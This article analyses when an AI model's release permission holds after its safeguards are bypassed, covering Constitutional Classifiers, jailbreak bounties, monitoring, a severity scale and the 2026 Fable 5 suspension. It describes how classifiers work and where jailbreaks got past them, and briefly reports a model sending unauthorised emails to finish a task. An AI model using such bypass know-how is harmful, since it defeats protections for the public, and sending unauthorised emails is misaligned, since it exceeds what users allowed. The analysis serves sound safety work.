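# Withdrawing a deployed AI model after its safeguards are bypassed

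## What a release permission rests on and how it can fail

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and computer code in reply to written requests. The most capable can also give dangerous help, mainly with breaking into computer systems and making chemical or biological weapons. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI release some of these models anyway, relying on safeguards, which are measures that keep users from getting the dangerous help. A release permission is a decision by a developer or a government that a model may be used with those safeguards in place. People keep finding ways past safeguards after release, which makes it unclear whether the permission still holds. This question became practical in June 2026, when Anthropic took its model Claude Fable 5 offline three days after launch, under a US government order that followed a report of such a bypass.

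### Commitments, thresholds and safeguards

These permissions are based on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer delays deployment until mitigations Y are in place. Anthropic built its first safety policy on this principle in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) post on the policy's third version.

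The "if" half of the commitment needs a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is often hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's recent models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Under the rule it followed in 2025, Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

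The "then" half consists of the safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Slower monitoring systems scan past conversations for signs of misuse, and access controls limit who may use a version with fewer restrictions. Developers layer these safeguards so that one may stop an attempt that another misses, an approach known as defence in depth. They also give classifiers a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, and expected users to find it frustrating.

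A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, which may be a harmless one inside the safety margin. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) define the universal kind strictly, as a procedure that anyone can apply to any question to get the same answer an unrestricted model would give. Real jailbreaks meet this definition to varying degrees, because many also make the answers worse.

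All of this assumes that the model runs on computers the developer controls and that users only send it requests. The developer can then retrain a classifier, ban an account or switch the model off. None of that is possible with open weights, because once a developer publishes the weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), anyone can run the model without the developer. They can also leave out the classifiers and, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, undo the refusal training. If such a model has a dangerous ability, a permission that rests on safeguards makes little sense. The primer sketches a blunter commitment for this case, which is not to publish the weights at all, but leaves open whether the benefits of openness would sometimes justify the risk.

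### The permission as an argument

Written out, the permission is a short argument:

1. The model has dangerous ability D.
2. Safeguards S keep the risk from D below an accepted level T.
3. So the developer may release the model.

Line 1 is the ability premise and line 2 is the safeguard premise. Fable 5 shows how much a release permission can depend on line 2. Anthropic launched it alongside Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners. Both products had the same ability, so the difference in who could use them came entirely from S.

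Clymer and colleagues develop this argument into a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. They define the risk as the large-scale harm one should expect from misuse, and they estimate it with a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

R = a · h · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts novices make in a year, *h* is the damage from a successful attempt, *f(t)* describes how much time *t* attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after that much time. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the model's contribution, which has to stay below T.

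In the formula, safeguards reduce risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose a plan needs 100 answers from the model. Without safeguards, an attacker could get ten a day and have them all in 10 days. If getting the requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days of work, the attacker doesn't reach the same chance of success until day 50, and many attackers will have given up by then. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows the structure of the safety case.) A universal jailbreak posted online cuts the 40 days to almost nothing for everyone who copies it. A narrow jailbreak saves some time on one kind of request, but most of the 40-day delay remains.

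A jailbreak therefore challenges the safeguard premise. It does not weaken the ability premise, and if anything confirms it, since the attacker has now seen the model use the ability. But a jailbreak weakens the safeguard premise only to the extent that it changes R, and one that yields nothing beyond what other tools already offer barely changes R.

That last point depends on which tools one compares with, and Anthropic has used two baselines. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which deals with weapons of mass destruction, counts only harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. Anthropic's July 2026 draft scheme for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks measures the gain against whatever tools are available on the day of the assessment. A competitor's release of an equally dangerous model doesn't affect the assessment under the fixed baseline,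 but under the moving one it can mean that the same jailbreak of the same model no longer counts. The moving baseline is therefore a fair measure of what one company adds, but a poor measure of whether the world is getting more dangerous.

### Two readings of what a safeguard must achieve

"Keep the risk below an accepted level" could mean that no serious attacker gets through, or that few do, at great expense and only briefly. Whether a given jailbreak voids the release permission depends on which of these the developer promised.

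The strict reading appears in the worked example of the Carnegie Endowment primer. A model that can coach someone through building a weapon of mass destruction may be deployed only if "a determined actor would reliably fail to elicit such advice". The example assumes an actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A developer can check the condition by hiring a red team to attack the safeguards and treating them as sufficient only if the team fails. On this reading, one serious jailbreak is enough to void the permission. Tricking the model into a harmless task that it refuses only as a safety margin does not count as serious, because it is no evidence that anyone could get weapons advice from the model.

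The policy in force at the time of the 2025 report required robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. In the report, Anthropic argued that this did not mean safeguards had to be "100% effective", partly because the policy also required monitoring and rapid repair, which would be pointless if the defences never failed. It also argued that almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when it made the commitment, and that the aim was to end that situation.

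On the tolerant reading of a release permission, bypasses should be rare, expensive to produce and quickly repaired. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* expresses this view most openly. The company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, used monitoring to catch successful attacks, and said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Since this reading expects a single jailbreak, the permission is void only if there is a pattern of them or a repair takes too long.

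Clymer and colleagues build the same tolerance into their safety case. Their imaginary developer has one month to make a deployment correction, which is any restriction or repair after release, the most extreme being to limit access to the model. They simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak and find that, with their example settings, the risk takes three months to rise above T, so a correction within one month is fast enough. They also say that the one-month figure is arbitrary and that the model's parameters are highly uncertain. The simulation therefore shows how a developer could defend a grace period, but not how long a real one should be.

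The tolerance makes sense only where harm is slow. If a universal jailbreak lets someone cause a catastrophe within days, a repair that takes a month is useless, and the paper leaves such threats as an open problem. Anthropic likewise assumes an attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and concedes that its protection is weaker against threats for which a little guidance is enough. Such threats leave no time for a repair, so the tolerant reading has the same result as the strict one.

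The best argument against the strict reading is that no current model would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a reason to expect this to last. A model learns the line between allowed and forbidden requests from examples. The learned line is always approximate, and attackers can search for the places where it is wrong. The same analysis reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, which would have ended a permission that rested on the strict reading.

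Anthropic objected that recalling models over a narrow potential jailbreak would, as an industry-wide standard, essentially halt new releases. That standard is harsher than the strict reading, which at least requires a serious jailbreak. But if someone patient enough could find a universal jailbreak in every model, the strict reading would have much the same effect. This is a drawback of the strict reading, but it doesn't show that the reading is wrong. The Carnegie primer accepts the drawback, holding that a developer who cannot meet the condition should not deploy the model.

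### What would refute each reading

The strict reading can be refuted by a single demonstration in which someone with realistic resources gets the dangerous help and others reproduce the result. People may still disagree about whether the help was dangerous, but they know what kind of fact would settle the question.

The tolerant reading is a claim about rates, and Anthropic deserves some credit for putting a number on it. In 2025 it predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten, which allows roughly 36 to 73 days a year. How many separate jailbreaks fit into that allowance depends on how quickly each is repaired. If repairs take one day, a new jailbreak could appear every five to ten days without breaking the prediction. If repairs take ten days, the interval has to be 50 to 100 days. A single jailbreak that stayed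 open for three months would exceed the whole year's allowance, so one jailbreak that is repaired slowly can do as much damage to the permission as many that are repaired quickly.

The prediction is hard to check in practice, although in principle anyone could do it by counting days. "Publicly known" means that an ordinary web search would find the jailbreak, so one that circulates privately does not count; Anthropic treats that as a separate and less likely threat. "Highly effective" is a matter of degree, and the company admits that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak has degraded the model's answers enough to fall outside the term. It also did not say over what period to measure, or what number would mean that the release had been a mistake. It said that it would "consider costly remediations" if such jailbreaks proved far more common than expected.

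The tolerant reading is also harder to disprove than the strict one. A bypass that a developer finds and patches within two days disproves the strict reading but is consistent with the tolerant one, as is almost any individual incident. This is legitimate, since a claim that something is rare always takes more evidence to overturn than a claim that it is impossible. But the developer holds much of the evidence (conversation logs, private jailbreak reports, repair times) and also has the most to lose from a bad result. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by having the developer set T in advance and act before the estimated risk exceeds it. Anthropic declined to go that far, arguing that nobody can yet confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe by this route. Both positions are defensible, but without a T there is no agreed point at which the tolerant reading fails.

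The word "costly" can be tested separately, and it may already be weakening. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the bounties it had paid outsiders for breaking its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 pairings. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic can use the system to find and close holes early. But estimates of the effort a jailbreak takes have mostly been based on human labour, and outsiders may learn to automate the work too.

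### Other ways a permission can fail

The safeguard premise can be false without any jailbreak, because the safeguards may not run on all traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

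A capability discovered after release is a different reason for withdrawal, and it concerns line 1 of the argument. The developer released the model believing that it lacked ability D, so it never put S in place. Tests can miss an ability because the model may do much better with different prompts, further training or extra tools than the testers used. In a 2024 review that it still publishes on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. It judged the risk of having seriously underestimated its models to be low. Had it been wrong, it would have had to build a safeguard from scratch while the model was already in use.

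A release permission can also fail because the model itself behaves badly. Safeguards against misuse assume that the danger comes from the user, and that assumption is wrong when a model acts outside its instructions. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports a mild case in which Claude Opus 4.6 on rare occasions sent unauthorised emails to finish a task. A classifier that looks for requests about weapons or hacking would not have blocked these emails, because the users had asked for nothing forbidden. Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

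## What public challenges showed about classifier defences

One way to test whether safeguards keep the risk low enough is to pay people to attack them. Anthropic has done this repeatedly with a defence it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Nobody fully broke the system in a private contest in 2024, but someone did in a public one in February 2025. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a successor to that defence and cited both contests in support.

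### How the classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, train their classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. Their chemistry version permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category on the list. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless requests so that the classifiers learn not to block them. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules and generate fresh examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

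The researchers train two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and after each token *k* the output classifier estimates

p(k) = probability that the complete answer is harmful, given tokens 1 to k

If p(k) rises above a chosen threshold, the system stops the answer there. Training penalises the classifier at every token for the gap between p(k) and the correct label for the whole answer, which encourages it to recognise a harmful answer from its opening words. This matters because the system cannot take back text the user has already seen.

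Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold widens the safety margin. No contestant could bypass a classifier that blocked everything, so the contest results below mean little without the refusal rates.

### The private bounty

Sharma and colleagues ran the first contest over two months with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for reporting security flaws, known as bug bounties. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. The participants knew how the defence was built. They received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had to find one jailbreak that worked on all ten. An automated grader used a checklist to judge each answer, which passed if it had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. A report could earn up to $15,000, and the organisers paid $95,000 in total.

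None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and only nine passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unrestricted model's to pass, no report passed on more than five questions, and the most successful participant passed on six across all their reports combined. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary reflects the low end of that range. The estimate relies partly on hours that participants reported themselves, and the researchers warn that it may be too high.

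One report appeared to show a universal jailbreak. An investigation found that a software error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The researchers blamed the deployment rather than the classifier, which is fair in a study of classifiers. But a release permission covers the whole deployed system, and an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of it. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic accepted that jailbreaks caused by faulty infrastructure count as real vulnerabilities.

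The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to use as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The contestants never attacked that version, so the evidence for it came only from automated tests, in which classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

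The researchers also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. They treated a weapons project as a chain of steps and gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, the rate their best participant achieved. With ten steps, the chance of detailed answers to all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. So a defence that often fails on single questions can still be useful against long projects. But the calculation holds only if the steps are independent, and with a universal jailbreak they aren't, because whatever works on one question works on the rest.

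### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic then opened the contest to everyone from 3 to 10 February 2025, challenging them to make a classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours. Two days in, the company added a $10,000 prize for the first person to get all eight questions answered and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

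No participant bypassed the system's safeguards on every question in the first five days, but four did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the participant who found it had to supply parts of the last answer himself. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. The four winners received a total of $55,000.

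The company's count of 339 participants included only people who had got past the first question, so four in 339 is the success rate among people who had already beaten the classifiers once. The four winners each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. Their methods did not carry over easily from one question to the next, since participants who had already got answers to seven questions needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

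Bypassing the classifiers did not invalidate any release decision, because none depended on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already available without them. Anthropic had released all its models up to then under its baseline protections, on the basis that they lacked dangerous abilities, and breaking a classifier does not change what a model is able to do. Anthropic had also presented the demonstration as a stress test before any use of the classifiers in its products. The contest rules determined who won the prizes, and Anthropic had not tied any release decision to the outcome.

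Three months later, however, Anthropic counted the same contest as evidence in favour of a release. That is defensible if the contest was meant to measure how much work a jailbreak takes rather than to show that nobody could find one.

### The release of Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stronger safeguards its policy required for models above the weapons threshold. The company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the classifiers as "central" to these safeguards, though at first they covered only biological weapons.

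The policy called for attack tests showing that people with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently extract seriously useful information. Anthropic's safeguards report relied on the February contest for this evidence. Few participants had succeeded, and those who did had needed dozens of hours and got less detailed answers than an unrestricted model would have given.

That last claim is weaker than it sounds. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed averaged between 59% and 75% of the unrestricted model's score. On the eighth, they scored higher than the unrestricted model, 4.8 points against 4.4. Anthropic acknowledged that participants usually moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the scores may be well below what their jailbreaks could have produced.

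An experiment in the same report gives better evidence about capability gain. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems. The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both. So the jailbreak got past the classifiers but gave the attackers little that they could use. The experiment tested only one jailbreak on small groups, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as unhelpful.

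The company also had to check whether the contest results applied to its new product, because the classifiers it planned to deploy were smaller than those in the February contest and were meant to refuse fewer harmless requests. It conceded that they might be less robust. To compare the old and new systems, it replayed attacks that had extracted detailed answers in earlier bounty testing. The prototype from the private contest blocked 93.1% of them, and the new system blocked 98.3%. This is reassuring about known attacks, but the test did not measure how well the new system would resist people who adapt their attacks to it.

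For that reason, the bounty that Anthropic (2025) ran on its updated classifiers matters more. It ended on 18 May, four days before the launch. The bounty and other tests found several jailbreaks, most of which produced badly degraded answers. Anthropic said it had effective remedies for all the jailbreaks.

Researchers also measured how fast they could repair the classifiers. They split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier contest by date, generated variations on the first half, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but wrongful blocks on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

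### Tests of the later versions

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the defence. The oldest used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The researchers replaced these with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. This was more robust but needed 50% more compute. They then built a two-stage cascade, in which a classifier that uses less compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier.

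The final production system screens traffic with a probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

The researchers again used eight questions, and an answer passed if it gave at least half the detail of an unrestricted answer. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to more than five questions, and universal if it did so for all eight. The top prizes ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

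| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

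Anthropic says the production system adds about 1% to computation when it guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The production system refuses one request in 2,000.

The gain in robustness is harder to establish from these numbers. If the production system had been as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 queries would have revealed about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none, assuming the queries were independent. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the prizes before testing the last two systems. The production system may well be the strongest of the four, but one vulnerability is too few to show by how much.

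The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system reported that they took 27 hours on average. The winners of the public contest in February 2025 had needed about 50. The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model Anthropic also used in its bounty just before the Opus 4 launch. Cunningham and colleagues do not say that the two setups were identical. If they were, the classifiers that launched with Opus 4 may have been easier to break than those in the public contest, as Anthropic had warned.

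Paid participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 queries. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What a challenge can establish

If nobody finds a jailbreak in N hours, and every hour carries the same small chance of success, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/N per hour. For the 4,720 hours of the private contest, that limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. The production system went an estimated 1,736 hours without one, which rules out only rates above one per 580 hours. The February demonstration, which counts as the failure in this series, produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. On these figures alone, the production system could be six times easier to break than the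 February prototype and still have produced no universal jailbreak in its 1,736 hours.

Counting all hours equally overstates the strength of the defence, since the February winners each needed at least 33 hours. The 183 participants in the private contest spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 each. Some no doubt spent far more, but many probably stopped before anyone would have had a realistic chance. If a thousand people each tried for five hours, the total would be 5,000 hours, but we might learn almost nothing about what one person could do in 200.

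The contests can support an estimate of what a jailbreak costs. Anthropic made one when it set its 2025 bounty at up to $26,000. It estimated that a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak, which comes to $520 an hour. The attacker in the Carnegie Endowment's strict example could buy such a jailbreak for $26,000, about half his budget. He would have to find a seller willing to forgo the bounty and deal with him, which Anthropic considers unlikely, but a price he can afford still doesn't meet the strict condition.

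The February contest was easier for its paid volunteers than a real attack would be, in two ways. An automated grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weak points.

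The organisers of the private contest selected people partly for their ethical judgement, and paid them once their answers reached half the detail sought. Someone who wants the weapon has reason to continue past that point and to keep any working jailbreak secret, and does not need answers to the organisers' particular questions. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so a different set of questions could have led to a quite different assessment of the same classifiers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI have also attacked versions of the defence, and the institute reports universal jailbreaks against every system it has tested, including Constitutional Classifiers.

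We can learn little about narrow jailbreaks from these contests, because they paid mainly for universal ones. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak even as the US government acted over one that the company called narrow. That claim could be true even if the narrow jailbreak worked.

Finally, the evidence goes out of date, since few systems had classifiers of this kind in May 2025 and Anthropic expected attackers to learn to deal with them. It promised to review its case for the safeguards at least once a year, and to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days of learning of a change that could seriously weaken that case. The safeguards report lists measures the company might then consider, including additional layers of defence, more powerful classifiers and higher bounties, but not taking the model offline.

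## Detecting a bypass and grading its severity

A developer can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and contests uncover only what paid volunteers choose to look for. The bypass behind the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 was found outside a contest. Researchers at Amazon found it, reports of it reached US officials, and Anthropic said the only evidence was verbal, according to CNAS. The company and the government also disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and there was no agreed scale for judging its severity.

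### How a developer learns of a bypass

The developer's own logs are the most direct source of evidence of a bypass. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic described using offline classifiers to look for attempted and successful jailbreaks in past conversations. These classifiers can be more powerful than the live ones because no user is waiting for them to finish. Anthropic also gives risky accounts a score called ARiES. An account can receive up to 35 points for the threat its user poses, including apparent intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection, and further points for how much the model contributed to the harm and for the actual or potential impact. The score combines activity in the chat service, the coding tool and the API, so an attacker gains less by splitting a project between them.

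Monitoring misses whatever its classifiers don't recognise. A request that gets past the live classifier because it looks like ordinary programming may get past the offline one for the same reason. The Amazon finding could well have been an example, since Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work.

Monitoring also depends on data retention, because nobody can review a deleted conversation. Business customers may want immediate deletion to protect confidential code or client data. The case for a minimum retention period, such as 30 days, is strongest for a model like Fable 5, whose release permission rests on safeguards that the developer expects someone to bypass. A weapons project may need dozens of answers over several weeks, each of which looks harmless alone, and an analyst can connect them only if the earlier ones still exist. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the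 developer can also search the past month for other people who used it. Thirty days is still short, because the logs would never hold more than about a third of a project spread over three months.

Bounties can uncover bypass methods that may not yet appear in any log. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic also checks whether its monitoring can detect the vulnerabilities participants find. But the programme seeks universal rather than narrow jailbreaks of the classifiers, so it gave people little reason to report something like the Amazon finding. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

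Researchers outside these programmes also find jailbreaks, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that these researchers lack effective ways to report their findings. Their results for Fable 5 can seem contradictory. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the nonprofit found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, writes that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bounty company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN had counted 130 jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 against Opus 4.8.

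Both results can be correct. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak only if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and it searched only public techniques. 0DIN has a commercial interest in finding jailbreaks, and its count of 11 doesn't measure how much any of them would help an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that specialists can get further than a search of public techniques. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days.

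Customers see how a model behaves in real work, but they are more likely to complain about a blocked request than about one that should have been blocked. A security team that gets a useful answer past an overcautious classifier may not think of it as a jailbreak. Customers also choose whom to tell about a bypass. Governments can pass on what they hear from companies or intelligence agencies, but they may be unable to share the details. CNAS proposes that the National Security Agency and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, set up a standing process to receive reports and reproduce the attacks.

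Public posts are the easiest reports to find but often the hardest to assess. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* mentions a well-known jailbreaker who claimed to have broken Fable 5. Such a claim may be exaggerated or concern something harmless. If it is genuine and includes the method, attackers can read it as soon as the developer does. Monitoring public posts also misses jailbreaks that circulate privately.

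### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

With this many reports, a developer needs a way to decide which ones matter. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for the defensive use of Mythos models. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes.

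| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools give the same help (0) | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences in the wrong hands (4) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many different offensive tasks |
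| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that techniques a standard red-team effort would find fall between the two ends of the discoverability axis. Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse because both involve expertise, but the first concerns expertise in hacking and the second concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that only a very skilled prompter can operate might still produce something that impresses a professional hacker. Unreliable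 output reduces capability gain because the attacker needs the expertise to pick out the answers that work.

The grading has four steps:

1. Score the capability gain, *g*. If g = 0, stop. The jailbreak is CJS-0.
2. Otherwise score breadth *b*, ease of weaponisation *w* and discoverability *d*, and add up g + b + w + d.
3. Convert the sum into a provisional level from 0 to 4, using fixed bands.
4. Raise the level if the scores understate the real danger. Never lower it.

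The stop in the first step makes sense if the scores work like logarithms, and Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Adding logarithms multiplies the quantities they represent. If each extra point stood for a threefold increase in risk (an invented figure), two extra points would mean nine times the risk. But a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do contributes zero risk however widely they share it, and adding scores cannot produce that zero. Without the stop, a public prompt that reliably produced textbook material could get a high total from the other three axes. Mitchell reports one example of such material, a harmless piece of database-attack code from common tutorials, which Anthropic rates CJS-0. Anthropic gives CJS-4, at the other end of the scale, to a publicly shared prompt that disables the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

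Anthropic gives three reasons for raising a jailbreak's severity level and says there may be others. A single output may be dangerous enough by itself, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. An example is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. The jailbreak may also exploit something so basic to the model that it will take a long time to repair, or it may combine with other unrepaired jailbreaks into something materially worse.

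### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. It gives three examples in which a jailbroken model finds the vulnerability. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could have found it, so the capability gain is large. A technique that finds only this vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but Log4Shell closely fits the first ground for raising a level, so a grader could raise the level despite that score.

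In the third example, set today, the vulnerability is well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in all three examples. The third shows that a later assessment can produce a lower level, because the ban on lowering a level applies only within one assessment.

### The Amazon finding

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic restored the model, it published test results showing that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration. On those results the capability gain is zero, so the grading stops and the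 inferred grade for the Amazon finding is CJS-0.

If the capability gain had scored even one point, the other axes would have counted, and some of their scores would have been high. The technique worked on several vulnerabilities, so breadth was above zero. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the jailbreak trivial, which suggests a high score for ease of weaponisation. Discoverability is harder to score because a technique gets zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential but full marks if it is very easy to find, and a trivial technique in a confidential report meets both conditions. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies reportedly also jailbroke the model, which is a reason not to rely on one reporter's discretion.

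The difference between zero and one for capability gain therefore matters far more than any other single point on the scale, and here it depends on Anthropic's comparison with other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos models. The comparison is good evidence about the results in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about what the technique could produce on other software. The most direct way to test Anthropic's claim would be to use the technique on software containing vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't.

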